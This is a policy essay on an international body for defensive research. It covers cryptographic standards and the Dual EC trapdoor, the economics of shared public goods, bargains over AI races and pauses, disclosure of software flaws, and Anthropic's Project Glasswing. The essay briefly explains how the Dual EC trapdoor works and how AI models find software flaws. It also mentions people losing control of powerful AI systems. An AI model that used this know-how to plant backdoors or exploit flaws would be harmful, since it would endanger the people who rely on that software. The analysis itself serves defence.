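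Some Europeans had expected an American winner, so the choice helped show that the contest was fair. Use of AES grew steadily. NIST's testing programme approved 45 products containing it in 2002 and 1,057 in 2018. In 2003 the US government allowed AES to protect its own classified information. A sponsor has less reason to weaken a design that protects its own secrets, so the body could ask its members to protect their secrets with the designs they sponsor.

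The organisers were also lucky that two of their fears did not come true. One was that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, would enter its own cipher. If that cipher had won, the competition would have looked rigged. The other was that the NSA would report a weakness it could not publicly explain, a problem the organisers never found a good answer to. A research body might well receive such a secret warning from a member's intelligence agency. It could ask its own researchers to look for the flaw and tell all members that it had received an objection with no evidence attached.

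AES is an unusually easy case. A cipher is short, and anyone with a computer and the right training can attack it. Few countries could test a vaccine as cheaply. Cryptographers already had regular conferences and journals, and Berson (2020) counts this community among the reasons for the project's success. In newer fields, the body might have to build such a community.

### The random-number standard

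A few years later NIST made a serious mistake with another standard. Encryption needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In 2006 NIST approved four ways of generating these numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual EC.

Dual EC starts with a secret number and two published values, P and Q. At each step it multiplies the secret number by Q to get an output, and by P to get the next secret number. If Q is 5, P is 35 and the secret number is 12, the output is 60 and the next secret number is 420. Someone who knows that P is 7 times Q can multiply the output by 7, get 420 and predict every later output.

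With ordinary numbers, anyone can work out the 7. Dual EC instead uses points on an elliptic curve, where finding the multiplier from P and Q is impractical. But the NSA chose the points, so it could have picked the multiplier first. The real system also drops a small part of each output, so an eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

Researchers had pointed out the possible trapdoor in Dual EC by 2005, and in 2006 others showed that its outputs were not random enough. Dropping more of each output would have fixed this and, as it turned out, closed the trapdoor too. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST agreed. Companies could generate their own points, but they had to include the NSA's to get a product with Dual EC certified.

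In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to influence standards and insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), from the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes assessments by outside experts. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, judged it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, though he believed NIST had acted in good faith. A NIST employee told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve a design that could have one.

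Public review worked in that outsiders found the problem before NIST approved the standard. But NIST was short-staffed and had no elliptic-curve expert at the time, so it deferred to the NSA. A research body could publish everything and still fail in the same way if it relied on one member's experts or had no duty to answer its critics.

Felten's remedies would suit the body. NIST could have chosen P and Q at random in a public ceremony, or put the output through a further step that made the trapdoor useless. The body could require a public reason, or a public random draw, for every number in a design. Rivals would then have less need to guess at each other's motives. Uncertainty about motives also made governments worry about hidden weaknesses in shared nuclear technology.

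A sponsor's motives are hard to guess because the same sponsor can both strengthen and weaken a standard. In the 1970s the NSA changed some tables inside the Data Encryption Standard without explaining why, and cryptographers suspected a trapdoor. They later discovered that the changes protected the cipher against a kind of attack that was not publicly known when they were made. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which weakened the cipher.

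Others may take over a trapdoor that one country made. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced one of the points in Juniper's version of Dual EC, which allowed them to read customers' traffic.

The distrust also lasted. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) dropped two more NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after experts from several American allies objected, even though the ciphers may have been sound.

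### China and Russia

AES protects much everyday internet traffic in China and Russia, but both governments have kept national ciphers. China published its main one, SM4, in 2006 after first keeping it secret, and Chinese rules require state-approved encryption in many important systems. Russia adopted a new cipher called Kuznyechik in 2015, alongside an updated version of a Soviet one. Both countries have reasons for this unrelated to trapdoors, such as supporting their own industries and controlling what people use.

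Open review has also been useful here. The French cryptographer Léo Perrin showed in 2019 that a table in Kuznyechik had a strong hidden structure, although its designers had said they picked it from randomly generated candidates. Nobody had turned this into an attack, but it gave foreigners a reason to avoid the cipher. SM4 did better and became part of an ISO standard in 2021.

A government that uses its own cipher loses less by staying quiet about flaws in AES, so it has less interest in keeping the common defence secure. But national ciphers also limit the damage from a flaw in any one cipher. The body should probably expect members to keep some national defences, and offer to test those in public too.

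### Replication by rivals

The body could make checks like the British visit to Moscow routine. Before recommending a defence, it would ask laboratories in at least two rival states to repeat the main tests with their own equipment, and it would publish all the results together, including any that disagree.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has hidden a flaw in a design, and that a good laboratory would find such a flaw half the time. If its own laboratory searches and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. If laboratories in two other countries search independently and also find nothing, it falls to 5 per cent.

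But a foreign laboratory might keep a flaw quiet so that its government could exploit it. If each of the two laboratories reported only half of what it found, the chance would fall only to 11 per cent. Foreign replication still helps, but it can't replace a country's own search. Smaller members with no suitable laboratory could share one with countries they trust.

Replication also works badly when laboratories share a source of error, such as a faulty batch of test samples. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reduces this risk by having separate teams build different detectors. Two of these teams announced the discovery of the Higgs boson together in 2012. Two such teams would be expensive for the body, but worth having for anything that many countries will install.

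### Governing the body

CERN is the obvious model for a laboratory that does original research for many governments. Its 1953 convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. The body could copy the publication rule, but a ban on military work would be hard to follow, because research on treating nerve-agent casualties or protecting power grids also helps armies. A more sensible rule would forbid weapons development and any project whose results only some members would see.

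In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) doubts that a CERN for AI would work, because CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and particle physics is a distinctive field. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which would cost less and suit research spread across many laboratories. But such a panel would only review existing research, and a shared defensive research body needs to do its own.

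Representatives of 195 states approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) says this makes governments more likely to accept the conclusions and use them in policy. But a full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. When approving one summary in 2014, governments removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the full report. A body that needed this kind of approval to publish software fixes would be useless, since any member could delay a fix for a flaw it was exploiting.

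Giving one scientist the final say is much faster. Britain did this with the international report on AI safety it commissioned in 2023. Governments could comment on the draft and record their disagreement, and the Irish representative noted a concern that the tone was too negative. But Britain had set the rules alone, which a rival might not accept. Pouget and colleagues recommend two separate AI reports, a slow one that governments help to write and a quicker one led by scientists. The research body could divide its own work similarly. Governments would vote on the budget and broad priorities, scientists would decide what the results showed, and any government could publish an objection alongside the results.

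At CERN each member has one vote, whatever it pays, and most decisions need only a simple majority. No single member can veto these decisions, but a majority can use the organisation against a rival. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia was not a member, but Russian scientists had worked there for decades. A research body meant to keep working during crises could require a very large majority to cut anyone off from its results.

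The largest funder can gain control without any formal power. CERN sets contributions by national income, and Germany pays about a fifth. The World Health Organization relies mostly on voluntary money, much of which donors reserve for their own priorities. It had to make deep cuts when the United States left. A cap on each member's share, payments agreed several years ahead and a reserve fund would all reduce a large funder's leverage. But with a low cap, the total budget would depend on what the poorer members could afford.

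Members would find it harder to steer the research agenda if a scientific board chose the projects, but its scientists may prefer interesting problems to useful ones. One compromise is to let any member propose a project and require the board to publish its reasons for every refusal.

CERN's convention forbids its staff to take instructions from any government. The body would need the same rule, though the rule could not stop a government from pressuring an employee's family at home. Mixed teams would make secret changes harder, and a permanent core of staff would make the body less dependent on experts on loan from national agencies. This core could be small. Frazier notes that fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run the crash tests at an influential American car-safety institute, and that they have worked there for decades on average.

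A neutral location helps but is a weak guarantee of neutrality. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 2020 journalists revealed that American and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines. A host country can also refuse visas or tap telephones. A headquarters in a rival's territory would raise more suspicion. China's choice of Shanghai for its World AI Cooperation Organization may do so in Washington. The body could spread its laboratories over several countries and keep full copies of its work in each, so that no host could shut it down or quietly alter a result.

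Some of the body's discussions should stay private. Between 1981 and 1986 the American and Soviet academies of science held eight meetings on arms control and agreed to issue no public reports, so that participants could speak frankly (Gottstein, 2011, *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future*). Scientists at the body would need the same freedom to admit that they were unsure, or that their own government was wrong. The evidence for a published defence would still have to be public, because a rival that did not attend the discussions has no other way to check it.

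## Why states would contribute, and when they would hold back

A body that every government trusted could still run short of money, because published defensive research is a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they helped to pay for it.

In a hypothetical example, a method for hardening power-grid software would cost 60 to develop and would be worth 50 to each of two rivals, A and B. Neither will pay for it alone, because a state that did so would lose 10. If they split the cost, each pays 30 and gains 20.

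Two states can manage this if each promises to pay only if the other does. The promise is believable because a state left to pay the whole 60 would be better off cancelling the research. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains why such promises weaken as the number of countries grows. Suppose ten states each value a method at 50 and it costs 300. If all ten share the cost, each pays 30 and gains 20. If one refuses, the other nine are still better off paying about 33 each than giving up, so the state that refused gets 50 for nothing. Even if three states refused, the other seven would still gain by paying. Barrett gives the real example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which other countries went ahead with after the United States stayed out.

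### The best effort and the weakest link

The harm from free-riding depends on how contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) contrasts two cases. In the weakest-link case, families on a low-lying island each build a stretch of sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. In the best-shot case, several batteries fire at one incoming missile, and a single hit saves the city. Hirshleifer finds that people come closer to providing enough in the weakest-link case than they do when contributions add up, and fall further short in the best-shot case.

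Discovery is mostly a best-shot good, meaning that one success is enough for everyone. The world needs only one working recipe for a vaccine, for example. An American charity paid for the research behind both main polio vaccines to protect Americans, and health workers now use them worldwide. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the extreme case of an asteroid heading for Earth, which one country would gladly pay to deflect even if nobody else helped. But according to a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, leaders who could supply such a good would still prefer that another country pay for it.

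If one rich state gains enough from a defence to pay for it alone, the research body may add little by doing the same work. It would add more where the cost exceeds any one member's benefit, as in the example of A and B. Barrett's precedents for this are CERN and ITER, a joint fusion reactor. The body would also be useful to countries whose problems no rich state shares. According to a study Barrett quotes, only 10 per cent of global research funds in 2000 went to the conditions that made up 90 per cent of the disease burden on the world's poorest people.

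Deployment is often closer to the weakest-link case, because a threat that takes hold in one country can spread to others. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a destructive program called NotPetya, which spread to companies in many other countries, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. Contagious diseases also spread across borders. Other defences protect only those who install them. For example, a hospital that filters its air is no worse off if a hospital abroad does not.

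Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's distinction to computer security. In the best-shot case, the participant that gains most relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. In the weakest-link case, everyone matches whoever gains least relative to its costs. Adding members with different costs therefore makes a best-shot system more reliable. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds protection very expensive.

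Cheaper defences can help more than one might expect, because they can make an attacker give up. In Varian's model of an attack, success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Suppose each unit of effort costs the defender 2 to protect something worth 100, and costs the attacker 1 to win something worth 80. Effort then costs the defender more relative to what is at stake, and the defender has to make its maximum effort while the attacker keeps trying. If research cuts the defender's cost to 1, the advantage switches and the attacker gives up. Real attackers have more options, but the model shows why a poor member might start to protect itself once the research body had made a defence cheap enough.

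In theory, weakest-link goods should suffer little from free-riding, because no other country can make up for one that neglects its part. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports that volunteers behaved much as the theory predicts when they chose in turn, but only partly so when they chose at the same time.

Smallpox eradication was harder to fund than the theory suggests. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without foreign assistance, which came to about $98 million. The United States alone gained about $150 million a year once it could stop vaccinating, so it could have paid for all the assistance and recovered the money within a year. Yet voluntary contributions were meagre, and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) concludes that success was not inevitable even though the benefits were more than 400 times the costs.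 A defensive research body should not expect rich members to pay for installing defences in poor ones merely because they would gain more than they spent.

### When a rival gains more

So far A has cared only about its own gain. Rivals also compare gains, because a government may fear that the other side will turn an advantage into power over it. The political scientist Joseph Grieco represents this by subtracting a fraction of the rival's extra gain from the state's own gain.

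Suppose B's power grid is in worse condition than A's, so the hardened software is worth 80 to B and 50 to A. If they split the cost of 60 equally, A gains 20 and B gains 50. If A counts B's extra gain of 30 as its own loss, the project is worth 20 − 30 = −10 to A, and A refuses. They could fix this by having A pay 15 and B pay 45, so that each gains 35. But A would have to know how much B gains, and B has a reason to understate how bad its grid is.

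Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but argues that it matters much less among several. It also matters less when the research is a public good, because A's refusal to contribute denies B the software only if the research cannot go ahead without A. In a body with thirty members it probably can, so A would save its contribution without holding B back.

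Powell (1991) argues in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that states' concern about relative gains depends on the constraints they face, above all on whether they could fight a war without losing too much. If they could, a rival can use today's gain to attack tomorrow. On this view, defences that make attack unrewarding would also make states worry less about who gains more from the next defence. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument and that Powell leaves out other reasons to care about relative gains. He seems right about the second point, because states also compete for status, and good defences would not stop that.

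Technology with both civilian and military uses makes the problem worse. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a leader and a laggard that each divide their resources between weapons and ordinary goods. Each keeps its own goods in peace, but in a conflict they fight over everything both have produced, and each takes a share equal to its share of the weapons. In an example built on this model, the leader starts with resources worth 100 and the laggard with 20, and sharing a technology raises the laggard's resources to 40.

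| Chance of peace | Leader's payoff, before and after sharing | Laggard's payoff, before and after sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 86, then 87 | 22, then 39 |
| None | 42, then 35 | 29, then 35 |

When peace is likely, the leader gains slightly from sharing, because there will be more to win if conflict comes. When conflict is certain, the laggard spends 35 of its 40 on weapons, where before sharing it could spend only 20. The leader has to arm more heavily too and ends up worse off. Camacho and colleagues conclude that leaders are more likely to block sharing when the gap is large and peace is insecure. They find some support in patent records from 1995 to 2018. Fewer patents flowed from leaders to laggards where there was conflict, measured by sanctions, and where the technological gap was wide. Patents are an imperfect measure of shared knowledge, and sanctions may restrict patenting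 directly.

In this model, the leader is always willing to share a technology that improves only civilian production. A research body would therefore win a leader's support more easily for air filters than for general methods of automating factories, even if the factories would also make filters. This is another reason to keep the body's programme narrow.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leading state might also share knowledge in return for restraint, a bargain modelled by Stafford and Trager. In their model, two states compete to build "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

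In each round, both states choose whether to do research. Research costs 1 and may yield a discovery, which adds one step to a state's knowledge. It may also cause an accident that hurts both states. At the end of the round, the leading state can share some of the steps the other lacks. Nobody knows how many steps it takes to reach the breakthrough. Until then, each step brings a benefit every round. The leader gets all of it if only the leader has reached that step, and the states split it equally if both have.

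Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older step, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing for good. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state is experimenting and the other receives methods that have already worked.

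Stafford and Trager give an example in which research yields a discovery 40 per cent of the time and one discovery in ten brings the breakthrough. The discount factor is 0.95, so a payoff in the next round counts for 95 per cent of the same payoff now. Each step is worth 0.9 a round. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 a round and the loser loses 4. Accidents reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 a round for every state doing research. In a race, each state loses 1.5 a round to research and accidents. Under the bargain, the leader loses 1.25 and the laggard 0.25.

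The bargain holds only if the laggard is exactly two steps behind. The odds in this table follow from the example's assumptions.

| Steps behind | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Would the laggard stop racing? | Would the leader share? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

A state one step behind has too good a chance of winning the race to give up. A state three steps behind would accept a deal, but the leader is then so likely to win that it prefers to keep the full benefit of its discoveries.

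Lower stakes can make the bargain harder to reach. If the harm from losing is 1 a round instead of 4, then whatever the gap between them, the laggard would stop racing but the leader would not share, because it has less to fear from defeat. This is a problem for a defensive research body, because good shared defences ought to make losing a race less harmful. In this model, that could remove the leader's reason to share in return for restraint.

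### Why cash may not work

The leader could offer the laggard money instead. A single payment fails unless someone can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and carry on racing. The weakness of regular payments is that the gap widens while the laggard is idle.

Suppose a laggard ten steps behind would give up even without payment. The leader will stop paying once the gap reaches ten. A laggard nine steps behind can predict this, so it starts racing again while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying at nine. The same reasoning applies at eight, and so on back to the start, so the two never make a deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap stays the same and the laggard can always threaten to resume the race.

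Stafford and Trager find that cash sometimes works where sharing knowledge does not. Sharing knowledge works better when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. Quick discoveries let the laggard predict when cash payments will end, and a distant breakthrough gives it many rounds to receive knowledge.

They also find that a bargain can survive when one side cannot see what the other is doing. If the laggard could do research in secret, it might still choose not to because the cost and the risk of an accident outweighed its chance of winning. If the leader could hide its discoveries, the two could agree that it would share one step every few rounds. But a leader that had made no discoveries for a while might have nothing left to share, and the laggard could not tell whether it had been unlucky or was cheating.

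Stafford and Trager released the paper as a preliminary draft and do not study how governments would measure a "step". Its numbers illustrate a mechanism rather than measure a real race. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that one side cannot simply hand over knowledge, because knowledge consists of evidence and a way of reasoning from it. The weapons laboratories' experience supports this, since their engineers often had to work together before knowledge was of any use.

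The laggard in the example also accepts certain defeat. It gets easily acquired knowledge for about 25 rounds on average, then loses 4 in every round after that. A small country might accept that, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States doing so if either believed the winner would dominate it.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main historical test of the idea. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected that they would be giving up something important and getting nothing for it. American intelligence analysts had estimated in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within ten years. The two powers began revising the text in the second half of 1967, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in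 June 1968 promised the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors would check that members did not use the technology for weapons.

Much as in the model, the countries that objected were close enough to a bomb to have bargaining power, but most were far enough from one to value civilian help. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager think this help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them.

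The historian Dane Swango disagrees that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it shared technology with some countries that stayed outside. The bargain seems to have become firmer after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Most of the main suppliers then began to require recipients to belong to non-proliferation agreements, and the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that this persuaded some states to join. American and Soviet security guarantees also reduced the need for a bomb, so it is hard to say how much the technology contributed.

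Help with civilian technology can also spread the ability to make weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists and supplying research reactors raised the risk. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes.

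Part of this pattern may come from countries that already wanted a bomb and sought civilian help as a first step. As Stafford and Trager point out, Fuhrmann also found that members of the treaty, which India never joined, were less likely to start a weapons programme. Sharing therefore seems safer when the recipient promises restraint and someone checks that it complies, though countries that want weapons are also less likely to make that promise.

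A research body that published to everyone would run the risk that Fuhrmann describes without the bargain that reduces it. In the model, also, only the laggard holds back, while the leader continues towards the breakthrough. Rivals that wanted restraint would need a separate agreement in which they offered each other something the body did not publish, such as equipment or places in its training programmes.

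*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two AI firms would both hold back. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race when the risk is low, but when it is high they can hold back and let safety catch up, because each knows that if it raced, the other would too. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a longer lead before its rival responds.

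Defensive research could encourage such rivals either to show restraint or to race. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier, because nobody has to wait as long. A better way of keeping AI systems under control would probably have this effect. But racing becomes more attractive if the research lowers the risk of disaster for any given gap between AI capabilities and safety. A defence that only made accidents easier to survive could do this, which would cancel some of its benefit.

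### Report a flaw or keep it

Suppose rival states have contributed, and all now run the same published software on their power grids. Each would most like the software to work at home and fail abroad, which undermines the interest they are supposed to share in keeping it sound.

Suppose A's engineers find a flaw. If A keeps it secret, its intelligence agency can get into B's grid, which is worth 10 to A. But if a hostile group finds the same flaw and attacks A, A loses 80. A does better to report the flaw if the chance of such an attack, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the value of the secret, which here means a chance above 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5 per cent.

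That chance depends on rediscovery, the independent finding of a flaw that someone else already knows. Two studies from 2017 give different estimates of how common it is. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret, together with working code to attack them. They estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a year, and that a flaw and its attack code lasted 6.9 years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 reported flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that at least two parties independently found 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year.

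If every rediscovery led to an attack, A's expected loss would be about 5 at the first rate, and A would keep the flaw secret. At the second rate the loss would be 12 to 16, and A would report the flaw. The studies probably differ because they looked at different flaws. Browsers attract many researchers hoping for a reward, while a group that hoards flaws will tend to choose ones that others are unlikely to find. Neither figure is exactly what A needs, because some people who rediscover a flaw report it, and A then loses only its secret.

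A government that counts only the chance of rediscovery will keep too many secrets, because secrets can also be stolen. For more than five years, the NSA used attack code known as EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. After learning of a theft, it warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April. In May, criminal software called WannaCry used the code to disrupt many organisations that had not installed the fix, including British hospitals and the Russian interior ministry. NotPetya used it the following month.

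The calculation changes most when a state can secretly repair its own systems. If A can protect three-quarters of its grid this way, its loss falls from 80 to 20, and it gains from reporting only if the chance of an attack is above 50 per cent. A secret repair is feasible for a few military networks but would be much harder across thousands of private companies, where an employee could leak it or a rival's spies could compare the old and new versions of the software. The common interest in effective defences is therefore strongest for software that many independent organisations use, and weak for anything a government runs itself.

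Governments can also learn about flaws before the public does. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. In the United States, a committee of government agencies decides whether to disclose flaws that officials have found. A research body would have to assume that its members hold back some of what they know.

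### What AI does to rediscovery

The 2017 estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find a flaw in the Linux operating system that he had already found by hand. It found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts when given about 3,300 lines of the relevant code, and in 1 of 100 when given about 12,000 lines. Anyone can repeat the search, and at the 8 per cent rate, 50 independent attempts would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Newer models are much more capable. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI system had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that until then only attackers had known about.

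Rediscovery has therefore probably become much more common for flaws that widely available models can find, which gives governments less reason to keep those flaws secret. Flaws are also easier to replace, so an agency that can quickly find more loses little by reporting one.

A government with access to an advanced laboratory's model that its rivals cannot match may find flaws that nobody else will rediscover for months, and it would have reason to keep those secret. Its decision to share would then depend more on the gap between the best models and the ones everyone else can use than on the average rate of rediscovery. A research body with access to a model close to the best could narrow that gap by searching the shared software itself. If it had a 50 per cent chance of finding any given flaw within a year, a state that kept one secret could not count on using it for long.

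### Rewards, early access and matched funding

Paying for reports of software flaws works better on independent researchers than on governments. A ministry that wants access to a rival's grid will not give it up for a few million dollars, but payment might persuade a researcher to report a flaw instead of selling it to someone who will exploit it. Brokers' prices are hard to match. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone, and in 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million. The body could pay less for flaws in its own software and still attract people who prefer legal work and public credit. Their reports would also make it harder for governments to keep flaws secret.

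Governments may care more about what they get in return for disclosing flaws. The body could give members that report serious flaws more places in its laboratories, or test more of their equipment. It would have to check that each report was new and useful, or members would report trivial flaws and keep the valuable ones secret.

Early access to results is a less promising reward. In the earlier example, ten states each pay 30 for research worth 50 to each of them. A contributor gains 20, so a state will free-ride unless the late version is worth less than 20 to it. The delay would have to destroy more than three-fifths of the research's value, which would leave non-contributors badly exposed and defeat the purpose of publishing to everyone. Early warning of software flaws would be even worse, because contributors could use it to attack the others. The body could safely offer contributors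 a say in which problems it studies, help with installation and early sight of designs that give an attacker no advantage. These benefits are modest but might be enough for states that already want to take part.

Matched funding lowers each contributor's cost. If B agrees to add one dollar for every dollar A gives, A gets 60 worth of research for 30, and the project becomes worthwhile for A. With many members, the body could collect pledges that take effect only once they reach an agreed total. That total should be high enough that a few refusals would stop the project. Members would still be tempted to go ahead without the states that refused, so the rule would need to be hard to change.

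The order of pledges may also matter. In Varian's model, if the state that values the research most commits first, it may offer nothing and leave a less interested state to pay for a smaller programme. He finds that asking the less interested state to commit first avoids this. Having all states pledge at the same time would also work.

Poor members need money for installation more than for research. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent. Under amendments agreed in 1990, rich countries paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and countries outside the agreement faced trade restrictions. A research body could copy the payments, but it would have no power to restrict trade, and cutting countries off from its results would harm everyone whose safety depended on them.

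States can also match each other's research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a state that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster as time goes on, and the other has less time to respond. The states therefore have to monitor each other more closely until monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example. If both states also do an agreed amount of safety research and let each other verify it, the pause can last 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes worth more and cheating becomes worth less. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

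These figures rest on assumed payoffs and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, so the comparison matters more than the dates. It suggests that rivals considering a pause should put some of their matched contributions into cheaper ways of checking on each other. The body would have to be careful about what else it published, because research that helped the follower catch up would leave less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's calibration, more than four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader.

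## Who should belong: one coalition or all the rivals

A body that shares its results with every country still has to decide who belongs to it. Anyone could read its designs, but members would also send engineers, vote on the budget and sometimes see results early. For AI, one option is a coalition of the United States and its allies, which would share with rivals only what it thought safe. Another is to include China from the start.

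### The case for a coalition

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), the Hoover Institution paper that calls for a "defensive agenda", contains the most detailed plan for a coalition. Zelikow and Cuéllar wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jason Matheny, whose questions for assessing a new technology came up earlier.

Their coalition would work out what the most dangerous people and governments could do with the most advanced AI, and what might happen if people lost control of a powerful system. It would then develop countermeasures and help countries prepare. Zelikow and colleagues compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle the pathogen. To find out what an enemy's AI might do, the coalition would probably have to train models and test them for "their capacity to do terrible harm". Intelligence agencies would also learn from this work what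 signs to look for if someone else was doing the same.

The inner circle would start with the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, which had already tested unreleased models together. Other allies could join, but none would get in automatically, not even Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States. China could belong to the outer circles. Zelikow and colleagues would welcome it into a group of countries that supply AI hardware and computing services, and they want it to stay in the international panel of scientists that reports on AI safety. Countries outside the inner circle would get guidance, protocols and eventually standards, but the inner circle would not share the harmful models or the most sensitive work on countermeasures.

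Zelikow and colleagues give several reasons for limiting membership. Companies control the technology, and governments have not yet settled how to work with them. Washington and Moscow took 18 years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement. They also think that bodies open to everyone have a poor record, citing the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention. This seems too harsh on the OPCW, which verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Its databank on protection was disappointing, but mainly because it depended on governments to volunteer their best work.

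The plan could also make the race worse. If Chinese intelligence learned that the coalition was training AI to cause terrible harm, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe that the purpose was defensive. American officials had trouble convincing others that their secret work on germ weapons was defensive when newspapers revealed it in 2001. China might well start a similar programme, if it does not have one already.

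### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic set up something like a private version of this coalition, called Project Glasswing. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

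By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Progress now depended on how quickly people could check each flaw, report it to the software's maker and fix it. Many of the flaws were presumably still unfixed at that point, so the list would have been valuable to an attacker.

Outsiders benefit from some of these repairs. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, for 27 years. Open-source developers publish their code, so anyone in the world can install their fixes as soon as they are released. But if a bank repairs its own private software, only the bank and its customers are safer.

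No Chinese institution was among the partners, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Chinese companies use much of the same open-source software, so they were exposed to the same flaws until the fixes came out. Anthropic consulted the US government before inviting about 150 more organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A Chinese official could reasonably have wondered what American intelligence agencies had learned in the meantime.

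American hawks were critical too. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, complain that Anthropic created "a privileged class of defenders" and only delayed the spread of the ability to attack. A note at the end of their article discloses that an Anthropic model largely wrote the section containing this complaint. Dodge and Hochberg are probably right about the delay, but a delay is useful if defenders fix their software during it.

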